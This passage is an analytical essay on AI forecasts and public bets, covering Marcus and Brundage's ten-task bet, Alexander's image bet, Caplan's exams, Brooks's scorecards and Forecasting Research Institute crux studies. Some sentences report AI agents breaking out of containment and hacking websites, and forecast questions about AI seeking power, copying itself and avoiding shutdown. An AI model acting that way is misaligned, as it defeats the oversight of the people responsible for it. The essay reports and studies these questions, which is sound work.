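In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain calculated for METR that the error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio could be from four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines, and that METR found no matching break in the capability indexes.

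The reports of late 2024 were partly right. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress since then came from later stages of training. But the larger GPT-4.5 did predict text better. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Techkoll reports that the prediction error of Anthropic's models kept falling during the same period, which also suggests that the obstacle was specific to OpenAI, not a limit of the method.

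### Marcus's replies

In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus wrote that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns". He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. The essay did make that argument, so he was relying on a reason he had already given, but it also suggested that gains in reasoning and common sense were already shrinking.

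Marcus's best reply is that progress came from methods added to pure scaling. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining error, but o3 scored about 20 points higher on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan, whose 2020 paper started the argument and who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining error does not reflect reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning trains the same neural network, so this reply defends a claim about scaling pretraining, not the essay title's claim about deep learning.

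Marcus also says that tool use supports his hybrid proposal. You On AI Field Guide's *Gary Marcus* quotes his remark that some recent systems "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI". A language model that writes and runs a program combines a neural network with symbols, and he proposed such combinations long before they were common. Still, the models that reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 mathematical olympiad did so without a proof checker. His definition is also very broad. If AlphaGo counts as a hybrid, so does almost any neural network connected to ordinary software.

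He is also right that models still state falsehoods confidently. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI attributed this partly to tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which encourages models to guess.

### Scoring a claim about a trend

Marcus's suggestion that deep learning was nearing its limits on reasoning and common sense was wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the gains since then have been much larger. He was right that predicting words is an incomplete measure of ability, that developers would need more than larger training runs, and that unreliability would be hard to fix. Nobody can test his statement that deep learning would prove "only a tiny part" of trustworthy AI, because he didn't say how to measure trustworthiness or each part's contribution to it.

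A single result can refute the claim that no machine will pass a given exam, but not the claim that progress is running out, because the next model might always disappoint. Marcus could therefore renew his claim in 2024 and again in 2025, though he has also made bets with definite terms. People who expect rapid progress could likewise have dismissed the slow year after GPT-4 as a pause.

The claim that deep learning was hitting a wall can be tested once it names a measure, a rate and a date. In September 2024 the best reasoning model scored 137 on Epoch AI's index. If progress had stopped completely, the record would still have been 137 in June 2026, and at the older pace of 6 points a year it would have reached about 147. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 that month. METR's original paper made such a testable forecast in 2025, predicting that within five years AI would be able to automate many software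 tasks that take a person a month.

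## Public bets and self-graded scorecards

A bet, unlike Marcus's claim about a wall, has to name a test and a deadline so that the two bettors can tell who won. They usually also choose someone to settle disputes, and the prospect of paying discourages them from claiming more than they believe.

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how the argument goes when the terms weren't written down. Aaronson writes that twenty years ago, even skeptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics. He thinks this has now happened, and he has changed his own view. He complains that other people claim nobody ever doubted AI would do these things, then name some new feat that would make them reconsider. He is probably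 right about some of them, but few people wrote down their old threshold, so it is hard to show who changed theirs.

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others made a bet with much more exact terms, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). They win if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't decide the bet. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho.

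Someone who risks an amount s to win an amount w breaks even if the chance of winning is

s / (s + w).

MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of explosive growth is 60 / (60 + 240), or 20 percent. If both sides care only about the money, Moll and Ho must think the chance is below 20 percent, but the bet doesn't show whether their estimate is 15 percent or 1 percent.

Careless terms can let chance decide a bet. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen quotes a skeptic called Freddie, whose bet on the American economy runs until February 2029. Freddie wins only if every condition holds, including unemployment of no more than 18 percent and no occupational category losing half its jobs. zeshen would take Freddie's side on everything except the condition on occupational categories, because some are so small that one could easily shrink by half.

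### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus had been looking for someone to bet against for years. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk to bet on his AI forecasts. Marcus offered Musk a million-dollar bet in 2024 and again in 2026. Musk answered neither offer, according to Marcus (2026) in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*.

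Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI after six years, did take a bet. He and Marcus published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on December 30, 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

They took the tasks from Marcus's earlier bet offers but dropped those that need a robot, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. A panel that both men accept will judge whether each task could be done with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built the system. Ten completely separate systems would not count.

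Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he breaks even at

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91 percent.

Both men have promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the bet decides only who picks the charities. This makes losing less painful for both in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the break-even point. They warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which would suit him even if he thought Brundage had an 80 percent chance of winning.

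The panel has until after 2027 to rule, so the table gives only a reading of the public evidence.

| Task | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and discuss its plot without inventing anything | Unclear |
| Do the same for a new novel | Probably met |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Met for small puzzle games, unclear for commercial ones |
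| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably feasible if software checks every citation |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Met on length, doubtful on "bug-free" |
| Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | No good evidence |
| Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar | No good evidence |
| Make a paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discovery with little or no human help | Arguable |
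| Translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably feasible |

Taylor thought in *2025 in AI predictions* that AI could perhaps already pass the novel test at the end of 2025, and models have improved since. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that AI can pass the video game test, but the games in ARC-AGI-3 are small, and "almost any new video game" also covers long commercial ones. One forecaster gave AI an 80 percent chance of playing *Pokémon* or something similarly difficult as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

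In programming, the requirement that code be bug-free is now a bigger obstacle than the 10,000-line length. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions AI agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, work that would take people weeks or months, though "not perfectly". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds AI strongest where results are easy and cheap to check. Few human programs of 10,000 lines are bug-free either, so a strict panel could fail almost any human programmer too.

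Marcus and Brundage have already softened the mathematics task. In its original form, AI had to translate arbitrary proofs from the literature. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, and after discussing them with Ernest Davis, who had devised the task, they settled on 20 papers from different areas. Each paper may rely only on results that existing libraries of formal mathematics contain, or that a limited amount of extra reading can connect to them. AI must get all 20 right, which is demanding. A system that succeeds on 95 percent of such papers would pass with a probability of only

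0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent.

If it had a 99 percent chance of succeeding on each paper, its chance of succeeding on all of them would be 82 percent. The Riemann proof showed that length is no obstacle, but the task is to translate other people's proofs, which often leave out steps that specialists find obvious.

Brundage can't win without at least one of the three hardest tasks (the book, the screenplay and the discovery), as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, pointed out to Marcus. Suppose AI is certain to manage the other seven, and has the same chance q at each of the hardest three, independently. Brundage then breaks even when

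1 − (1 − q)³ = 0.91,

which makes q about 55 percent. He therefore needed to think it more likely than not that AI would write a Pulitzer-caliber book by the end of 2027, and likewise for the screenplay and the discovery. Early forecasts on the site Metaculus gave him a 17 percent chance of winning, as Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows.

The results in mathematics have improved his prospects. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely as hard as most work that wins a Nobel Prize, but the panel might not count mathematics as science, and a human mathematician guided the search. OpenAI's October papers involved less human help. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for them, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do a great deal with them. A discovery changes a field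 only after other people absorb it, and people have barely started to absorb these.

Losing the bet wouldn't require Marcus to change how worried he is about AI. Both men agreed that if AI completed eight tasks, that would be strong evidence it had become general, but neither tied the result to catastrophe. Marcus already worries about rapid progress outpacing work on alignment.

### How Marcus marks his own forecasts

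Two days into the bet, Marcus predicted with high confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of the year. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if none did so reliably. A year later, he counted the prediction as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. Taylor, who had no stake in the bet, also counted it as correct.

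In September 2026, Marcus put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero". This was before ARC Prize published Astra's scores and before the Riemann proof, but the count was already severe, since Taylor had thought nine months earlier that the novel might count as a pass. A panel judges the bet so that neither man's own count decides it.

Marcus also reported that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 had come true, but several were very safe. He had predicted separately that unreliability, hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would persist in generative AI, and only a nearly flawless system could have proved him wrong on any of the three. These predictions were still worth making because some people did expect such a system, but his score shows little about how well he predicts uncertain outcomes.

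Marcus's scoring of his 2024 predictions was more open to dispute. He judged all seven of his main predictions "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3. One was that the year would bring no massive advance, by which he meant no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. He was right by that definition, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 that year. But it did introduce reasoning models, and someone who considers those a massive advance would mark the prediction wrong. Elsewhere, Marcus admitted that he had been "flat out wrong" to doubt that investors would keep funding OpenAI so generously.

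### A bet about a fox wearing lipstick

In June 2022 Scott Alexander made a bet about compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the right relation. Image generators at the time could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but they tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user asked for it on the fox. A commenter called Vitor thought truly solving this was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

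Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet with Vitor. On June 1, 2025, the best available image generator would get ten attempts at each of five prompts, such as "a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick". Alexander would win $100 if it got at least three of the five right in every detail. If he and Vitor disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would judge.

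After three months, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. Google's Imagen had drawn the scenes, with robots in place of people, and he gave it three out of five. Readers objected, so Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge AI, had his staff grade the same pictures, and they gave it one out of five. They accepted a cat in a top hat, but thought the bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe and a supposedly red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander then withdrew his claim to have won.

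Forecasters also expected success too soon. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), they gave a 90 percent chance that some model would satisfy Chen during 2023. Surge's staff checked again in January 2024 and gave the best model two out of five. At the end of that year, one reader gave Google's next generator, Imagen 3, four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, while Alexander gave some of its pictures three.

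In the final test, ChatGPT's image generator got all five prompts right on the first try, and Gwern ruled that Alexander had clearly won. He accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won on the terms but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander had reported that the generator still failed on a longer prompt, which put the fox, the raven, the basketball and a newspaper in one picture. The result counts against Vitor's view of how hard the problem was, since few people thought human-level AI existed in June 2025. Vitor could reply that five prompts don't show that the problem is "truly" solved, but he had agreed to let them decide the bet. The terms didn't concern danger, and Alexander doesn't report any change in Vitor's view of risk.

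### Caplan's exams

The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) recounts the economist Bryan Caplan's outstanding betting record. He gave ChatGPT his latest labor economics exam, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued that at least 95 percent of new technologies promise far too much, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. A reader replied that anyone who always predicts failure will be right 95 percent of the time but miss every technology that matters.

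In January 2023 Caplan bet $500 at even odds against Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI that Barnett chooses, and Barnett wins if it gets an A on at least five. Caplan marks the answers himself, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok. Barnett paid his $500 in advance. If Caplan loses, he will return that money and pay Barnett another $500.

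GPT-4 came out that March. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked its answers to the original exam as strictly as he could, but warned that he had never taught the subject. Caplan then marked a fresh attempt and, in Bet On It's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, reported with "surprise and no small dismay" that it scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

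Caplan first suspected contamination, because he had posted about the exam on his blog. He tested this by giving GPT-4 an exam for a new course, and it beat every student. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he called GPT-4 "the real deal" and compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he touched the wounds. Caplan doesn't seem to have formally conceded, and he doesn't need to before 2029, but he changed his mind in public within three months. His judgment as grader deserves extra weight because it went against his own interest.

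Caplan changed his mind about AI's ability. He has a separate bet about its danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky couldn't collect his winnings if that happened, so Caplan paid him at the start, and Yudkowsky has to pay him back with a profit if humanity is still here on January 1, 2030. GPT-4's exam results don't affect that bet, and Caplan had not given exams as a reason for feeling safe.

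### Barnett and Besiroglu against short timelines

Nine months before he bet on AI's success against Caplan, Barnett had been betting the other way. In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave a better than 30 percent chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven milestones:

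- over 80 percent on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge
- over 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, without a calculator
- over 80 percent on the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run that uses 10³⁰ calculations, or hardware worth $1 billion
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed
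- a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles of driving itself

Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one milestone by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at odds of 3 to 1 in their favor. This bet comes closest of those here to a stated condition for concern, because it was a reply to a claim about danger.

The odds didn't fit that claim very well. Someone taking the 2030 version risked $3,000 to win $1,000, so they needed to be at least 75 percent confident. The post had claimed only a bit over 30 percent. Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30 percent chance should think the milestones far more likely. Other commenters replied that an AI unable to wash dishes could still take over by breaking into computer systems.

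Two people took the bet. By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose, and he conceded on March 16, 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline. Tamay Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost even if they had not conceded, because by the end of 2025 AI had passed 90 percent on MATH and reached gold-medal scores at the olympiad.

Barnett attributed his defeat only partly to AI's speed. In a retrospective, he wrote that the bet had been a bad one even for someone who expected slow progress, because the milestones were easier than he had realized. On MMLU, for instance, random guessing already scores 25 percent. His explanation has some merit, but he had chosen the milestones, and in 2022 he defended them as tasks that would look trivial only to a system close to AGI. He did admit the error before the deadline.

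Barnett also changed his forecasts. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes him arguing for faster timelines in a debate, with a median estimate of 10 to 15 years until AI pushes American growth above 5 percent a year. His view of the danger is less clear, though nothing suggests that losing the bet made him much more afraid. He has put the chance that all intelligent life goes extinct this century at around 1 percent, but that estimate does not count scenarios in which an AI kills everyone and survives.

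Besiroglu also moved to the other side of a bet in March 2025, when he wagered that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, for at most $100,000 each. He got odds of 3 to 1 from Daniel Litt, the mathematician who had questioned Marcus and Brundage's proof task. Litt had conceded by August 2026, more than three years before the deadline, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

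All four bets have gone against the person who doubted AI, which makes skeptics look worse than they may deserve. Someone who bets that AI won't do something by a certain date can lose at any time before then but can't win until the date arrives. Marcus therefore can't win until the end of 2027, and Moll can't until the end of 2033. Optimists who set short deadlines have often missed them, and Taylor found that most forecasts about 2025 in a convenience sample had overestimated AI's progress.

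### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, has argued for decades that claims about AI are exaggerated. In 2014 he wrote that AI was a tool, not a threat. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of predictions with dates attached, covering self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050.

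Brooks predicts that an event will happen no earlier than a given year, that it will happen by a given year, or that it will not happen in his lifetime, which he defines as before 2050. When a date passes, he marks the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says that he has never changed the original wording, and judges that his predictions have held up "pretty well" and that he was slightly too optimistic overall.

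In mid-2026, Brooks marked seven more of his predictions in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, some up to 18 months early. That left 19 open, including five he doesn't expect to happen in his lifetime. He gives no overall total of hits and misses. Six of the seven are "no earlier than" predictions, and he marks them all correct. The seventh was that tourists would be flying to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. Both companies in that business have paused their flights, and he concedes that he was too optimistic. Yet he introduces the spaceflight results by saying that events guarantee both of his predictions there were correct, so his score for the seven could be either six or seven.

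About four-fifths of the dates in Brooks's tables are "no earlier than" or "not in my lifetime", which delay can never prove wrong. If people first land on Mars in 2090, his prediction that nobody would use cargo there before 2032 will still be correct. Brooks says he expects to check that prediction off as "not wrong" even though he now thinks it was wildly optimistic.

The predictions were still meaningful, because in 2018 many people expected these developments much sooner. Brooks said that driverless taxis would not reach ten major American cities before 2025 or fifty before 2028. Waymo was in five by 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026. He also said that electric cars would not make up 30 percent of American car sales before 2027. His pessimism offended some readers, but the share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent.

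In 2026, he marked the fifty-city prediction correct because he couldn't see how Waymo would expand fivefold in 2027. He is very likely right, but he based that grade on his own forecast for 2027.

A scorecard also leaves out predictions its author decided not to publish. Brooks recalls that in 2018 he almost predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. That was a sensible decision, and it also improved his scorecard.

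### Did Brooks foresee language models?

In 2018 Brooks predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He counts this prediction as correct because language models became the next big thing in 2023, but he admits that he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date.

The phrase "beyond deep learning" is a problem because language models are deep learning, and the same review describes them as built on top of deep networks with many more layers. The neighboring predictions suggest that he had a successor to deep learning in mind in 2018, since one of them was that the popular press would be announcing the end of the deep-learning era by 2020. As worded, the prediction has not yet come true, and its deadline is 2027. A generous grader could say that he foresaw the timing of a major change and was wrong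 only about its source.

Brooks also predicted when there would be a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployment in 2025. ChatGPT was in public use by the end of 2022, so if it qualifies, he was too pessimistic. But its first version remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. If long-term context means that kind of memory, his dates look about right.

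The five new predictions he made in 2025 will be harder to score. One is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Another is that language models able to explain which data led to their answers will be the key to deployments that aren't "annoying/dangerous/stupid". He gives no measure for any of these words, so the result in 2036 will depend on his own judgment.

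### One taxi ride, scored twice

In January 2025 Brooks added a category he calls "hemming and hawing". It covers achievements that look like something he had said would take much longer, but that he thinks fall short of what companies promised. His main example is the driverless taxi.

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, "even in a restricted geographical area", before 2032. By 2023 passengers in San Francisco could pay for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel and choose where to get in and out within the service area. If those rides count, Brooks was wrong by about nine years, his largest error on self-driving cars.

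Brooks would say that they don't count. He argues that in 2018 people understood a driverless car to be one that needs no human help, and Waymo's cars get a lot of it. When a car needs help, remote staff can tell it to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers come out to close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars stopped at dark signals to ask a person for confirmation, and the backlog of requests helped block intersections. If "driverless" means free of all such help, no city has the service he described, and his prediction is still on course to be right.

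The stricter reading is defensible, but the prediction doesn't mention remote help, and Brooks introduced the new category only after the taxis were running. He also applies the stricter reading unevenly. For the fifty-city prediction he agreed to count "Waymo style services where a remote human operator can intervene", which didn't hurt his score because Waymo was nowhere near fifty cities. The same concession on the 2032 prediction would change it from a success to his worst miss. Alexander faced a similar choice over the llama's bell, and his score fell from three to one when someone else graded it.

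## Forecasting studies that asked skeptics what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose research co-authors include Philip Tetlock, has put the same questions to groups of people who disagree about AI risk, whereas Brooks and the people who made bets chose their own. In 2023 it also asked the groups which events would change their estimates, and by how much.

### The persuasion tournament

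*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. They went through four stages of discussion. The rules rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a motive to argue well.

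*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much.

Critics doubted that the participants had really engaged with each other. Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk. One participant did not notice anyone with much machine learning expertise, and another said that discussion declined over the months. The forecasts also closed on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

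### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, the institute tested these explanations with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change each side's views. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts whose tournament forecasts of extinction from AI had been below 1 percent. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended many of them.

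The institute paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read essays on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarize that person's view.

By the end, both groups could state the other's arguments well, but their estimates had barely moved. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, a reason unrelated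 to the skeptics' arguments.

Such stubbornness is common but not universal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34 percent reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

The skeptics were less dismissive than the label suggests. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's median of 88 percent. But the skeptics expected the consequences to take much longer. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among skeptics and 2045 in the concerned group.

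A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought the focus on extinction was misleading, because other extremely bad outcomes seemed about five times as likely. The wording accounts for some of the gap between the skeptics and the concerned group. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median rose to 1 percent, but the concerned group's was 32 percent.

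### What a crux is worth

In the study, a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. Participants and staff came up with about 250 candidates, most of them about events that might happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

For each question, a participant estimated the chance c that the event would happen and the chance p₁ of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then worked out p₂, the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen, from the participant's overall estimate p:

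p₂ = (p − c × p₁) / (1 − c).

One of the study's illustrations is a skeptic who puts the risk at 1 percent. She thinks some event has a 20 percent chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 3.37 percent. If it doesn't happen, her estimate must fall to

(1 − 0.2 × 3.37) / 0.8 ≈ 0.41 percent.

The value of the question is the average improvement she can expect in her forecasting score from learning the answer:

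value = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₂, p),

where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the expected cost of sticking to the old estimate p when the right one is q. For this skeptic it comes to

0.2 × 0.0175 + 0.8 × 0.0023 ≈ 0.0053.

Learning for certain whether AI will cause the catastrophe would be worth 0.056 to her, and this question is worth about 9.5 percent of that. At least half the skeptics had a question worth roughly that percentage or more to them. The corresponding figure for the concerned group was about 5 percent.

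This measure gives little weight to a dramatic event that someone considers very unlikely. It also reflects a rule that a consistent forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can expect at most a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent. One skeptic discovered this rule during a call, after estimating a 50 percent chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic realized that the forecast was probably too low already and raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again, to one in a million.

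### The top cruxes

The table shows the median answers to eight of the questions. "Risk" is the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens. The starting medians were 0.1 percent for skeptics and 25 percent for the concerned group.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
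| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
| An AI swings a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
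| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

The most valuable question for the skeptics was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether alignment researchers would. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. That inference is reasonable, but such a change is a poor stated condition for concern, because an outsider can't tell from it what the evidence would be. The condition would also never be met if every superforecaster waited for the others to change their minds first.

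The skeptics' other leading cruxes were more concrete. They doubted that AI could kill everyone and that it would seek power by default, so they wanted to see lethal technology or an AI grabbing power. Several popular topics had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group, including faster American economic growth, government-mandated testing, and AI that writes review articles and hit apps by itself. Participants also disagreed about what explosive growth, the subject of MacAskill's bet, would imply for the risk. If world output grew by 15 percent in a year by 2070, ten of the 22 would raise their risk estimates, eight would lower them, and four would not change them.

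The question about evaluators, which names METR under its old name, ARC Evals, did most to bring the two sides together. The study illustrates this with a skeptic it calls Blake, who put the risk at 0.2 percent, and a concerned participant it calls Yael, who put it at 22.9 percent. If METR or a similar group reported these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 percent and Blake only to 0.22 percent, so the gap between them would widen to about 30.3 points. If nobody reported them by the end of 2030, Yael would drop to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Their combined forecast gave the report a 22.2 percent chance, so the gap they should expect is

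0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

or one point less than at the start. Even the best question the two sides could find would therefore leave nearly all of their disagreement in place, and most of the convergence would come from Yael relaxing if nothing happened.

### The cruxes by late 2026

AI has met the mathematical condition with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The qualifying problems were the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved Millennium Prize problems and the unsolved problems from David Hilbert's 1900 list. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers was supposed to decide whether AI had supplied the key pieces of a solution, but for Navier–Stokes that is hardly in doubt.

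Aaronson thought that even skeptical computer scientists would once have named a solved Millennium problem as one sign that it was time to panic. These skeptics, however, had said in advance that it would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. They gave the event a 20 percent chance, twice the concerned group's figure. The median concerned participant expected to become slightly less worried if it happened. A participant who was unmoved by the news in 2026 would therefore be consistent with the published responses.

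The break-ins of summer 2026 come closer to an event the skeptics said would matter. The question about a developer disabling a power-seeking AI counts hacking as one of the relevant behaviors. But the developer must also try to disable or destroy the system in response, and ending a test run might not qualify. If it did, the median skeptic's estimate would double to 0.2 percent. The break-ins do not settle the METR question, which requires evaluators to find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

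Most of the questions run until 2030, when Rosenberg and colleagues expect to learn which group made the better short-term forecasts. Someone will then still have to ask the skeptics whether they have revised their estimates as promised.

### Promised updates and real ones

A numerical prediction of how someone will update their estimate is much easier to check than Ng's remark about Mars or LeCun's about cats, because it gives the direction and size of the change in advance. However, the study suggests that people are poor judges of what will change their minds. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates within two months because policymakers were paying more attention.

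The answers also depended on how long people thought. One question described two AI disasters by 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, concerned participants gave a median answer that this would raise the risk to 37 percent. After about an hour, the median was 17 percent, lower than the group's starting point. Individual answers to the longer version ranged at least from 6 to 90 percent.

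With eleven people in each group, chance also affects the rankings. The researchers tested the rankings' stability by repeatedly drawing random samples from the participants. The skeptics' top crux beat each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples, but much of the order below it was due to chance. The participants were paid volunteers who appear under pseudonyms, so nobody outside the institute can hold a particular person to a promise. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, and their answers are weak evidence of what would persuade a well-known critic with a reputation to protect.

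### Forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
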